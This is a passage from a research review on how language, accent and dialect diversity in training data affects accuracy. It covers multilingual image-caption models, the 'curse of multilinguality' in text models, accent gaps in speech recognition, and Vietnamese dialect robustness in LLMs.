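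Training length does seem to matter. When Nguyen and colleagues trained for 1.28 billion examples instead of 128 million, the best model with translated captions reached 42.7% on ImageNet and the best with original captions reached 42.3%. The advantage of translated captions on ImageNet shrank from 1.3 points to 0.4, while their advantage in GeoDE's worst region held at 2.0. Pouget and colleagues trained their main models about eight times longer still, so a small loss on ImageNet would fit the trend. But when Nguyen and colleagues combined the original and translated selections, the lead over the best original-caption model grew with longer training, from 2.0 points to 3.3, and ImageNet accuracy reached 45.6%. The combined set also had more unique pictures, many with two different captions, which may matter more when a model goes through its data many times.

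The most likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues had fewer good English pairs to choose from. They had only about 40 million English pairs in total, and their English-only model did best with the top 16 million. Adding the next 4 million lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 28.3% to 27.7%. With so few good English pairs, replacing a badly captioned picture from the United States with a well-captioned one from Japan can improve even ImageNet accuracy. Pouget and colleagues drew on a collection of billions, so a picture from Japan more often replaced a usable English-captioned one, which was probably more like the pictures in ImageNet.

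On this view, developers with plenty of English data give up some ImageNet accuracy to gain accuracy on worldwide pictures, while those with little can improve on both. Neither study tested this directly. Researchers could do so by repeating Pouget and colleagues' comparison with only a small random part of WebLI and checking whether the loss on ImageNet became a gain.

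## Whether adding languages costs accuracy in English

The ImageNet loss that Pouget and colleagues found is an example of the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of fixed size gets worse at the languages it already handled well because it has to learn many others. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2020 paper on text models by Alexis Conneau and colleagues, who found that adding languages improved performance at first, especially in rare languages, but eventually lowered it.

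Several things could cause the loss. If the total amount of training stays the same, each Turkish caption replaces an English one. Even if the model trains on as much English as before, it has to fit more into the same number of parameters. The added text may also be of poorer quality. Longer training can fix the first problem and cleaner data can fix the third, but the second requires a bigger model, which costs more to run.

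### Keeping the amount of English constant

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed the main experiment in *MetaCLIP 2* to rule out the first cause. They trained CLIP-style models on web pictures with captions left in their original languages.

Chuang and colleagues replaced the original CLIP's single English word list with separate lists for more than 300 languages, mainly from Wikipedia. Separate lists avoid confusion between words that look alike, such as MIT the university and "mit", the German for "with". A caption that matches a listed concept then stays in the training set with probability

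min(1, t / n),

where n is the number of captions in that language that match the concept and t is a threshold. Rare concepts keep all their captions, while common ones lose many. With the threshold of 170,000 from Meta's earlier English collection, a word found in 17 million captions would keep about 1% of them. But in a language with only 100,000 captions about dogs, that threshold would remove none, and dogs could crowd out rarer subjects. The researchers therefore gave each language its own threshold, chosen so that rare concepts made up the same share of matches (about 6%) in every language.

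About 44% of the resulting pairs were in English. To keep the amount of English constant, the researchers made each training batch 2.3 times as large. All counts in the table include repeats.

| Model | Captions | Pairs seen | English pairs seen | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 13 billion | 79.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 13 billion | 78.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 billion | 13 billion | 80.4% |
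| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 13 billion | 81.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 13 billion | 6 billion | 79.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | All except English | 17 billion | none | 71.4% |

Adding other languages to the training data lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by an average of 2.5 points across 37 tests, although the amount of English stayed the same. ViT-H/14, which is about twice the size, gained 0.9 points on both measures. The paper's headline result is a rise from 80.5% to 81.3% on ImageNet, but the 80.5% is the score of Meta's earlier English model, not the one trained for this comparison.

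The worldwide model made this gain with a larger training budget, since it saw 2.3 times as many pairs. Its larger batches also gave it more incorrect matches to tell apart at each step, which may have helped. An English model trained on 29 billion pairs might have improved just as much, but the researchers didn't train one. The result still shows that a large enough model can train on 16 billion pairs in other languages without getting worse in English. The smaller model's loss is evidence that size matters, though the researchers ran each setting only once and the differences are small.

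The worldwide run on 13 billion pairs does keep the training budget fixed. In that run, the larger model scored 0.9 points lower on ImageNet, a modest loss given that it was trained on less than half as much English.

The model trained only on captions that software had classified as non-English still reached 71.4% on ImageNet, with the classes named in English. It had probably seen some English, though, because such software makes mistakes and captions in other languages also contain English words and brand names.

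### How much of the loss came from balancing

Chuang and colleagues tested their way of choosing data on a smaller model, ViT-B/32, keeping the total at 13 billion pairs. The model scored 67.5% on ImageNet with English data alone and 61.1% with worldwide data when the English threshold was applied to every language. Giving each language its own threshold raised the worldwide score to 64.7%.

A developer who used the English threshold throughout would therefore have measured a loss of 6.4 points and might have blamed the number of languages, although more than half of the loss came from poor balancing.

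The remaining 2.8-point loss is about three times the loss in ViT-H/14 under the same fixed budget. This fits the idea that bigger models lose less accuracy, and may partly explain why Pouget and colleagues saw a substantial loss with a small model.

The vocabulary used to split captions into pieces also affected accuracy, though mostly in languages other than English. Replacing the worst of four vocabularies with the best raised ImageNet accuracy by only 1 point with English class names, but accuracy with the class names translated into 280 languages rose from 26.1% to 32.7%.

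### Landmarks improved more than household objects

The same ViT-H/14 models also took the tests with pictures from around the world.

| Captions | Pairs seen | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |
| All except English | 17 billion | 68.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% |

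Chuang and colleagues say that changing only the mix, from 13 billion English pairs to 13 billion worldwide ones, significantly improves performance on these tests. The improvement is clear on landmarks, where accuracy rose by 13 points. On Dollar Street, the share of correct first guesses did not change, and the share of pictures with the right label among the top five guesses rose only from 63.3% to 63.7%. Accuracy on GeoDE rose by 0.9 points, but the gain disappeared with longer training.

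Pouget and colleagues found the same pattern, with large gains on landmarks and small ones on household objects. For a developer with a fixed budget, then, training on worldwide captions teaches a model a lot about particular places with a small loss on ImageNet, but helps much less with naming objects such as stoves and soap. The paper does not break down its Dollar Street scores by income, so accuracy may have risen on photos from poorer homes and fallen on those from richer ones.

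### Raising seven rare languages to 1% each

A dataset can include a language but contain very little of it. In WebLI-100B, Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together make up about 0.8% of the data. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1% and filled the other 93% with the original mix. Their medium-sized model processed 100 billion examples in training with either mix, so the amount of training was the same. The table gives error rates for the version that drew on the full dataset.

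| Test | Original mix | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures and captions, seven rare languages | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Matching pictures and captions, other languages | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Naming objects, ImageNet | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Naming objects, Dollar Street | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| Naming objects, GeoDE | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Naming landmarks | 45.7% | 44.3% |

The rare languages gained about 5 points, and the losses elsewhere were mostly a few tenths of a point. Accuracy in matching pictures with English captions improved slightly. These results are what we would expect from Rolf and colleagues' formula.

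The gains varied a lot by language. When the model had to find the right caption for a picture, its error rate fell from 79.5% to 65.8% for Swahili and from 71.4% to 60.2% for Filipino, but stayed at 63.5% for Hindi, which was already the most common of the seven languages. Maori started at 0.001% of the data, or about a million picture-caption pairs, so reaching 1% meant showing the model each pair roughly a thousand times. The model still chose the wrong picture for 96.2% of Maori captions, down from 99.6%.

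Repetition was more useful for Bengali. In the smallest version of the collection, showing the same Bengali pairs about nine times as often cut the error in finding captions from 90.8% to 76.0%. Using the full collection in its original mix, with a hundred times as many unique pairs in every language, cut it to 63.8%. Repetition therefore gave about half the improvement that the full collection did.

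The test also included Quechua, which the researchers couldn't rebalance because their language-detection software didn't support it. Extra data in seven other rare languages helped those languages, but the error rate in finding Quechua captions fell only from 93.9% to 93.4%.

The extra captions also did not make the model better at recognising objects in the places where people speak these languages. Its error rate rose from 6.6% to 7.5% on African GeoDE pictures and fell from 66.3% to 65.4% on pictures from the poorest Dollar Street homes, but changes this small could be due to chance.

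### How much room do extra languages need?

Researchers have studied the capacity problem in more detail with text models, which are cheaper to train in many versions. They usually measure the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study with 774 training runs, fitted the formula

loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β,

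where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text per language. L is the floor that no amount of training can get below, and A, B, α and β are constants. The middle term is the cost of a limited model, and it grows with the number of languages. The last term is the cost of limited text, and it shrinks slightly as languages are added, because they help one another. With four times as many languages, the middle term grows by about 16% and the last shrinks by about 5%.

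To serve four times as many languages without any of them getting worse, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would need 32% less text than before. Because computation grows with both model size and the amount of text, training would take about 3.8 times as much as the original, only slightly less than training four separate models. A single model would still be easier to run.

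These estimates assume equal amounts of text in every language, which is possible for rare languages only if their text is heavily repeated. Longpre and colleagues also found that performance in English dropped the most when languages shared a model. English was among the five most helpful training languages for 19 of the 30 languages they compared, but other languages helped it less in return.

Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, tested capacity more directly. Their models read text as images, so they can process any script. The researchers started with English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Traditional Chinese, then added languages while keeping the amount of data per language the same. Going from 4 to 16 languages lowered performance on the original four on all five sets of tests. Less exposure to those four can't explain the drop,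 so this is good evidence of a limit on capacity, at least for a small model (86 million parameters).

A 16-language model with 307 million parameters recovered the losses and beat the small four-language model on every test. But the researchers didn't train a four-language model of that size, which might have done better still. MetaCLIP 2 provides stronger evidence because Chuang and colleagues trained English and worldwide versions at both model sizes.

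There may be no fundamental reason for capacity to run out so quickly. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meaning needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. The proof applies to an ideal arrangement of that space, which ordinary training may not find. The curse did appear in the paper's experiments, and its severity depended on the data, the computation and the test.

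### Too many languages or bad text?

Foroutan and colleagues think people blame the number of languages too readily for lower accuracy. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), keeping English at 40 billion tokens while raising the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each of these languages kept its natural share of the remaining text, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages.

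The researchers repeated the experiment with a method that gives rare languages a larger share of the training data, so that a language with 100 times as much text as another gets only about four times its share. English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, while the change in English test scores was within the margin of error. The researchers call this a "curse of data quality" because boosting rare languages brings in more noisy text.

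At their natural shares, the last few hundred languages probably supply so little text that adding them hardly changes what the model learns, which would explain the first result. That result doesn't conflict with those of Longpre and colleagues, who gave every language an equal share. Noisy text could plausibly explain the second result, but boosting rare languages also leaves less room for German and French, which the researchers say help with English. Separating these effects would require cleaning the rare-language text and training again with the same shares.

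Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues (2026), in *ÜberWeb*, compared cleaned and uncleaned text. They work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Cleaning the English half raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, and cleaning the other half raised English scores by an average of 1.2%. These are relative gains, so a 1.2% gain would raise a score of 45% to about 45.5%. Each change helped in 12 of the 13 language pairs.

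The mix stayed at half and half throughout, so this is good evidence that better text in one language can help another. Carranza and colleagues go further and attribute the curse of multilinguality to correctable faults in the data. These experiments can't establish that, because none compares a bilingual model with one trained on English alone. A model could gain 1.2% from cleaner Hindi and still be worse at English than if it had been trained without Hindi. The company also generates rephrased text as part of its curation, so the gains don't come only from removing bad pages.

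Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether English data hurts performance in other languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss in other languages was stable until English made up about 40% of the data, then began to rise. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English did no harm even at 60% of the total. As in MetaCLIP 2, languages seem to interfere with each other much less when the total amount of data can grow.

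### Bigger models and the rarest languages

A bigger model may protect accuracy in English without helping rare languages much. In *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, De Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà (2026) compared two multilingual CLIP models, one with an image encoder about seven times as large as the other's. They mapped which parts of 210 driving photographs best matched each of 11 words, such as "bicycle", in 13 languages. They then scored how well each map overlapped with the English one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

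Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish, the three languages classed as low-resource, overlapped less with English than the others did, by 0.114 in the smaller model and 0.143 in the larger one. Overlap improved for Arabic but got worse for Basque and Luxembourgish. Within each model, every language used the same image encoder, so the differences between languages must come from the text side.

The scores measure agreement with English, not accuracy. If the larger model became better at locating bicycles in English but not in Basque, the overlap could fall without the Basque results getting worse. Basque speakers would still have missed out on the improvement.

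Kesen and colleagues found that training on several languages helped a model handle scripts missing from its training data, but adding more languages did not reliably help further. They trained one model on English alone and another on the same total amount of text divided among four languages. The four-language model was better at sorting sentences by topic in unseen scripts, including N'ko and Ethiopic, which look nothing like the scripts it had trained on. Going from 4 languages to 16 lowered scores on that task in unseen scripts but raised them on a test of grammatical analysis. A larger model also gave mixed results.

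## Accents in speech recognition

A speech recogniser that works well for one accent of English can fail on another. Adding recordings of an accent to the training data may help people who have that accent, and a greater variety of voices may also help people whose accent is missing from the data.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the clips from black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

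Some of the black speakers used African American grammar as well as pronunciation, and either could have caused the errors. To separate the two, the researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words. Error rates were still about twice as high for the black speakers (with Microsoft's system, the most accurate of the five, 13% against 7%). The gap therefore came mostly from pronunciation and rhythm. Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause was too little audio from black speakers in the training data, but they did not train models to test this. The black speakers all lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so part of the gap may be regional.

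Accents still make a large difference to speech recognition accuracy in 2026. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on spontaneous speech collected from YouTube, with ten hours for each of six English accents. The table gives word error rates for the best system on each accent and for two well-known open models, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's OmniASR.

| Accent | Best of 15 systems | Whisper Large v3 | OmniASR 3B |
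|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.0% | 7.9% | 21.7% |
| Filipino | 10.8% | 13.7% | 44.7% |
| Singaporean | 12.4% | 14.0% | 44.2% |
| Chinese | 13.0% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 15.3% | 17.6% | 44.2% |
| Scottish | 23.7% | 27.2% | 54.2% |

Scottish English was the hardest accent for the best systems. Most Scots are native speakers, so the problem isn't limited to people who learned English later in life. The videos also differ in noise, speed and subject, and some Scottish speakers may use Scots words, so accent doesn't explain all of the differences between rows. The table has no American or southern English row for comparison, so it can't show how much these accents reduce accuracy.

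### Fifteen speakers or one

Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, separately varied the number of speakers, the amount of speech from each speaker, and the diversity of accents in training data to see which helps with unseen accents. A developer with the budget for a few hours of recordings could spend it on any of the three.

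The researchers started from MMS, a 300-million-parameter model that Meta had trained on speech in many languages, and trained it further on small amounts of transcribed speech. For English, they trained on Americans reading audiobooks and tested on people whose first language was Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish or Vietnamese. For Spanish, they trained on speakers from Mexico and tested on four accents from Spain. For Mandarin, they trained on speakers from Anhui province and tested on seven other regions. They measured the character error rate in all three languages.

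Using five hours of English from 15 people instead of one lowered the error rate on the unseen accents from 19.8% to 15.6%. The same change lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 7.4% in Spanish and from 23.1% to 21.3% in Mandarin. The total amount of speech was fixed, so each person in the larger groups spoke for less time.

Another set of results from the paper shows where the gains come. (The figures for 15 speakers differ slightly from those above.)

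| Speakers | English, 5 hours in total | Spanish, 5 hours in total | Mandarin, 2.5 hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 7.8% | 60.3% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 7.5% | 51.6% |
| 15 | 15.7% | 7.2% | 39.9% |

In English, most of the benefit came from the first ten speakers. The Mandarin error rate fell by 20 points, but a model that gets 40% of characters wrong is close to useless. With so little data, the extra speakers may mostly have helped the model learn to transcribe Mandarin at all. With five hours of data, going from 1 to 15 speakers lowered the error rate by less than 2 points.

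The researchers also trained English models on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American speaker. Errors on other American speakers fell steadily as the hours increased, but errors on the non-native accents stayed at around 20%. Five hours from 15 people therefore worked better for unseen accents than 40 hours from one person. With at least five speakers, recording each for longer did help with unseen accents, though sometimes less than adding new speakers. In Mandarin, ten people recorded for 10 minutes each gave a better model than five people recorded for 30 minutes each, even though the total was a third smaller.

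This is strong evidence that a developer with a small budget should look for more speakers first. It is weaker evidence about accents, because the extra speakers may have made the model better for everyone. Yong and colleagues do not report how their multi-speaker models did on American accents, so their results can't show whether the gap between accents narrowed. *More Speaking or More Speakers?* (2022) reports a similar benefit from adding speakers on a general English test. With ten hours of transcribed speech and 100 hours without transcripts, going from 24 speakers to 120 cut the word error rate from 28% to 23%. When all the speech had transcripts, the gains became small at around 185 speakers.

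The English test was also small, with only one speaker for each of the six accents, so an unusual voice could affect the result. The Spanish test had 647 speakers, so a single voice would matter less, and training on more speakers helped there too.

### One extra speaker per accent

To test the effect of accent diversity, Yong and colleagues fixed the number of speakers and the time each one spoke. For English, they began with 20 American speakers, then replaced one with an Irish speaker, another with a British speaker, and so on, up to five accents. They did the same with 15 speakers each for Spanish and Mandarin. As they added accents, errors on unseen accents in English and Spanish fell slightly at first and then rose again. In Mandarin, adding accents did not help at any point.

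Yong and colleagues conclude that accent coverage may matter less than people had thought, which is true of the very thin coverage they tested. Even with five accents, 16 of the 20 English speakers were American, and each new accent had one hour of speech from one person. The researchers chose this design because real collections are similarly lopsided. In one large English collection, the United States and England account for nearly 95% of the recordings with accent labels. The experiment is therefore a good guide to the effect of adding a few speakers with less common accents to such a collection, but it provides little evidence about training sets divided evenly among many accents.

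The choice of accents may also have limited the benefit. The added speakers were native English speakers from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, while everyone in the test had learned English as a second language. There is no obvious reason why training on New Zealand accents should help a model understand a Vietnamese speaker. Adding a mix of Thai, Turkish and Nigerian speakers, for example, would have been a more promising test.

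The base model matters too, because its earlier training probably included the first languages of many test speakers. It may already have learned some of the sounds they carry into English. Although the accents were unseen in the last stage of training, the model's training as a whole was not limited to American speech. A model without that multilingual training might have gained more from additional accents.

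*Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks* (Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues, 2023) compares two models of the same kind trained on different mixes of accents. The first training set was about 100 hours from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The speakers had American, English, Australian, Canadian or Scottish accents, and Americans supplied 64% of the hours. The second set was 100 hours balanced across the same five accents. On nine accents missing from both sets, including Indian, Malaysian and Welsh, the word error rate was 23.7% with the original mix and 23.9% with the balanced one.

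The tiny shares in Yong and colleagues' experiment therefore weren't the only reason accent diversity looked unhelpful. But Prabhu and colleagues made the mix more even without adding any accents, and their five accents again came from countries where most people speak English as a first language. Balancing didn't lower the average error rate for the five training accents either; it rose from 14.1% to 14.7%. That average could hide an improvement for Scottish speakers, because American speakers supply more than half of the test speech for those accents.

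Data for a better test already exist. *The Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge 2020* (2021) describes training data with 20 hours from each of eight accents, including Chinese, Indian, Russian and Portuguese, all recorded on phones in fairly quiet rooms. Spanish and Canadian accents appear only in the test data. Researchers could train one model on 20 hours of a single accent and another on 2.5 hours of each of the eight, with the same number of speakers, and compare the two models on Spanish and Canadian accents.

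### Why speakers can stand in for accents

People who share an accent label still differ in pitch, speed and how clearly they finish their words. Americans from Texas and Boston also pronounce many vowels differently. A model trained on only one speaker can't easily separate the features that identify a word from those that belong to the speaker's voice. Training on 15 speakers gives it many examples of the same word in different voices.

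For any measurable feature of speech, such as the length of a vowel, the variation among speakers splits into two parts:

total variance = variance within accents + variance between accents.

The total variance in a feature of speech, such as vowel length, is the average variance among people with the same accent plus the variance of the accents' averages. In an invented example where the variance in vowel length is 900 within accents and 225 between them, 80% of the total variance is among people with the same accent. Recording more Americans would then cover most of the variation, and replacing one of 20 Americans with an Irish speaker would add little.

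This explanation fits the results, though nobody has tested it directly. It also implies that more speakers can replace more accents only where the accents' ranges of pronunciation overlap. If speakers with some accent regularly pronounce "v" as "w" and no American does, recordings of a thousand Americans won't include any examples of it.

Accent labels are also crude. Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings of black speakers from an existing collection of interviews in three places. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, but 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. A linguist counted features of African American speech in a sample of the clips and found about four times as many per word in Princeville as in Rochester. A developer who collected ten hours from "African American speakers" in Rochester would have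 had data for that category, but little of the speech that the systems transcribed poorly.

### Training on the accent itself

The evidence is much clearer for accents that the training data covers. Yong and colleagues trained comparison models on speakers with the test accents and treated the accuracy of these models as the upper limit for the others. Even in Mandarin, where adding accents brought no benefit, models trained on Anhui speakers were less accurate than the comparison models, although doubling their hours of training speech closed much of the gap.

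The English version of that comparison may overstate the benefit of local data. The training and test recordings both came from L2-ARCTIC, a collection of 24 non-native speakers reading aloud, and the researchers split them by speaker but apparently not by sentence. The comparison model could therefore have trained on other speakers reading the test sentences in the same style.

*Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, before any training on Indian English, a recogniser got 25% to 26% of words wrong for three Indian speakers. Training on real recordings of other people with that accent cut the error rate to between 10% and 12%. Training on 500 artificial recordings that imitated a single Indian speaker cut it to between 15% and 19%, achieving about three fifths of the reduction from real recordings.

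Speech from one person was enough to improve recognition of other people with the same accent, but speech from a single American speaker did not improve recognition of non-native accents, regardless of the amount used. Speaker variety seems to matter most when the target accent is missing from the training data.

Training on local recordings can also narrow an accent gap that remains in a very large system. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) tested Whisper on speech from north-east and south-east Scotland. Whisper did much worse on this speech than on a standard comparison set, where its error rate was 3.6%. Further training on local recordings reduced the difference. Some of the initial gap may have come from transcript style, or from Whisper having already trained on the comparison set.

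### What AfriSpeech taught Whisper

Many things change when a developer adds local recordings, as *AfriSpeech-200* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023) shows. It is the largest collection of African-accented English in this literature, with 200 hours from 2,463 speakers in 13 countries and 120 accent labels. Contributors read general and medical sentences aloud. The researchers then fine-tuned a medium-sized version of Whisper on the general recordings, on the medical recordings, and on both together.

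| Further training | African speech, general | African speech, medical | Standard audiobook test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 39.2% | 16.6% |
| General sentences | 18.6% | 52.5% | 35.1% |
| Medical sentences | 46.4% | 26.6% | 56.8% |
| Both | 19.2% | 24.2% | 41.8% |

Training on both general and medical sentences greatly improved recognition of African speech. But training on general sentences alone made the medical results much worse, even though African speakers recorded both kinds. If the model had mainly been learning accents, training on one kind should have helped with the other.

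Much of the gain must therefore have come from learning the vocabulary and the required format. The contributors read punctuation marks aloud, so a model had to learn to transcribe "comma" as ",". The sentences also contained African names, drug names and blood-pressure readings. Format may also partly explain the rise in errors on the audiobook test, from 16.6% to 41.8%. Even so, this kind of training may make a model worse for other users.

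Training on the new recordings had mixed results for the accents they covered. Whisper's error rate fell from 33.8% to 19.7% for Igbo speakers and from 32.7% to 21.8% for Yoruba speakers, both from Nigeria. It rose from 14.2% to 21.1% for Afrikaans speakers and from 21.6% to 31.1% for Kinyarwanda speakers. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that Whisper may already have been trained on plenty of speech in the accents for which its error rate rose. About two thirds of the recordings came from Nigeria, so they were far from an even sample of Africa.

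### Accents left out of training

Olatunji and colleagues also report that errors fell by an average of 44.4% on 20 accents absent from the training set, compared with 16.2% on accents included in it. This would be surprising if the benefit came from training on the same accents used in testing.

The labels explain some of it. One of the "absent" accents is "Yoruba, hausa", but the training set has thousands of clips of each. Another is "Ijaw(nembe)", and the training set includes both Ijaw and Nembe. Contributors described their own accents in free text, so a new combination of words counted as a new accent. Nearly all of the other 18 labels refer to Nigerian languages or places. The result is decent evidence that training on many Nigerian speakers improves recognition of other Nigerians' speech, but it doesn't show that recordings from Nigeria improve recognition for people in a country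 with no recordings.

Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, ran a cleaner test on the L2-ARCTIC dataset. For each of its six non-native accents, they fine-tuned a small speech recogniser on the other five and tested it on the one left out. The average word error rate fell from 17.9% to 12.6%, and it fell for every accent. For Vietnamese speakers, the hardest group to recognise, it fell from 29.2% to 21.8%.

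This result is the best reason to think accent diversity may matter. The added accents were non-native, like the missing one, whereas Yong and colleagues added native accents. Dahal and colleagues argue that the same changes, such as shifted vowels and substituted consonants, recur across accents. Using this idea, they gave the model separate add-on components for six types of sound, such as vowels and nasals, and trained those instead of the whole network. The average error on missing accents then fell further, to 10.0%, with no additional recordings.

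However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of accents. The new recordings matched the test in style and perhaps in wording, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on the same number of hours of native speech recorded in the same way. The starting error rate is also puzzling, because the same untrained model averages 30.8% in the paper's main test. The gain from other non-native accents is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

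More data from many people also helps with unseen accents. Prabhu and colleagues trained a second model on about 620 hours of speech from Common Voice, with nearly the same mix of five accents as the 100-hour set.

| Training speech | Five covered accents | Nine unseen accents |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 hours | 14.1% | 23.7% |
| About 620 hours | 6.0% | 13.5% |

Errors on the unseen accents fell by 43% with the larger training set, even though it added no new accents. In the single-speaker experiment, by contrast, extra hours did not reduce errors on unseen accents. The smaller set was a random sample of clips from the larger one, so the larger set probably had more speakers as well as more hours, and the results can't separate the two effects. Errors on the covered accents fell by an even larger percentage. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 9.6 points to 7.4, but the model went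 from making 1.7 times as many errors on unseen accents as on covered ones to making 2.2 times as many.

Recognition of an unseen accent also seems to depend on how similar the training accents are to it. After 620 hours, the error rate was 8.0% for Welsh speakers and 21.3% for Singaporeans. Prabhu and colleagues also built a model with a separate set of learned adjustments for each training accent. New Zealand speech had an error rate of 18.7% with the Australian adjustments and 24.7% with the American ones, while Indian speech did best with the American ones. A developer choosing which accents to record should probably consider their similarity to the missing accents as well as their number.

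### Very large systems

Whisper's first version was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, which presumably included far more accents than the training data of any of these small models. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) uses recorded conversations to compare it with wav2vec 2.0, a smaller research model. Whisper was much more accurate and more consistent across accents. The researchers suggest that it may have been trained on more, and more diverse, English data. The comparison can't separate the effects of the amount and diversity of data, and the models also differ in design.

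Covering more languages does not replace covering more accents of one language. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) introduced a Meta system that can transcribe more than 1,600 languages. In Tu and colleagues' results, its 3-billion-parameter version made two to three times as many errors as Whisper on the six English accents. This may be because the system, which was built to cover many languages, is worse at spontaneous English in general.

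Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, examined whether the gap in error rates between accents has closed as systems have grown. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, each with a standard American or British accent for comparison. For each set, they measured the gap between the standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points.

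The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, L2-ARCTIC, the system that did best on Vietnamese English still had an error rate 10 points higher on it than on American English. Some new systems were far worse on particular accents than earlier ones, by as much as 65 points. With only 16 systems, the researchers could have missed a modest decline in the other sets, and some of the systems were built for purposes other than accurate English recognition. The results show that a newer system isn't necessarily a safer choice for someone with a minority accent, but they can't show what effect more varied training data would have had.

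Such losses go unnoticed partly because developers often don't check for them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 uses of a test set in the systems' technical reports, and only 12 involved a test set designed to include several accents. None of the five uses in the Omnilingual report did.

The Omnilingual team planned for some variety of speakers when it commissioned new recordings. For each of roughly 350 to 400 languages, it aimed to record ten native speakers for an hour each. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, the English gains began to level off at about that number of speakers. In some languages, the team couldn't find ten people in time, so those it did find recorded more than an hour each to reach the ten-hour total. Having fewer voices is likely to hurt recognition most for speakers whose accents the recordings missed.

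## Dialects in language models

Dialects differ from the standard language in words and grammar as well as accent, so the problem also appears in typed text. Developers can collect text or speech from people who use a dialect, or use a computer to alter standard text so that it varies roughly as dialects do. If training on altered text helps a model handle dialects missing from its training data, then part of the benefit of diverse data is a general tolerance of variation rather than knowledge of how people in a particular place talk.

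### The same question in two dialects

Researchers usually test a model by asking it each question twice, once in the standard language and once in a dialect, with the same correct answer. They then measure the drop in accuracy, or count harmful flips, which are questions the model gets right in the standard language but wrong in the dialect. The drop in accuracy can undercount harmful flips because the model also gets some questions right only in the dialect, and these offset some of the flips.

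In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), Tran, Chau and colleagues took 400 questions in standard Vietnamese and had people from six dialect regions rewrite each one. The tasks were naming the emotion in a social-media post, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding an answer in a passage, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. Across ten models, the average score fell 2.82 points on the rewritten questions. It fell 6.17 points for the dialects of the central coast from Quang Binh to Hue, but rose 0.42 points for northern rewrites, which are close to standard Vietnamese. For the central dialects as a whole, the harmful-flip rate was 6.54%.

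Performance fell most on finding an answer in a passage, by an average of 5.21 points. The passages were in standard Vietnamese and the questions were in dialect, so the models had to match words across the two.

A small drop in score does not always mean that a model performs well in dialect. GPT-4o had the highest score in standard Vietnamese (77.8%) and lost only about 1 point on average in dialect. Vistral-7B, a model adapted to Vietnamese, lost only 1.5 points, but it scored just 51.3% in standard Vietnamese. The smallest model scored exactly 33% on the sentence-inference task in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialects, probably because it chose the same one of the three possible answers nearly every time.

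These drops may be larger than those in everyday use, since the researchers chose questions with words that vary by region. Reviewers also judged that 6.5% of the rewrites lost the original meaning and another 21.4% kept it only partly. Unless later corrections fixed all of these, some of the drop comes from questions whose meaning changed.

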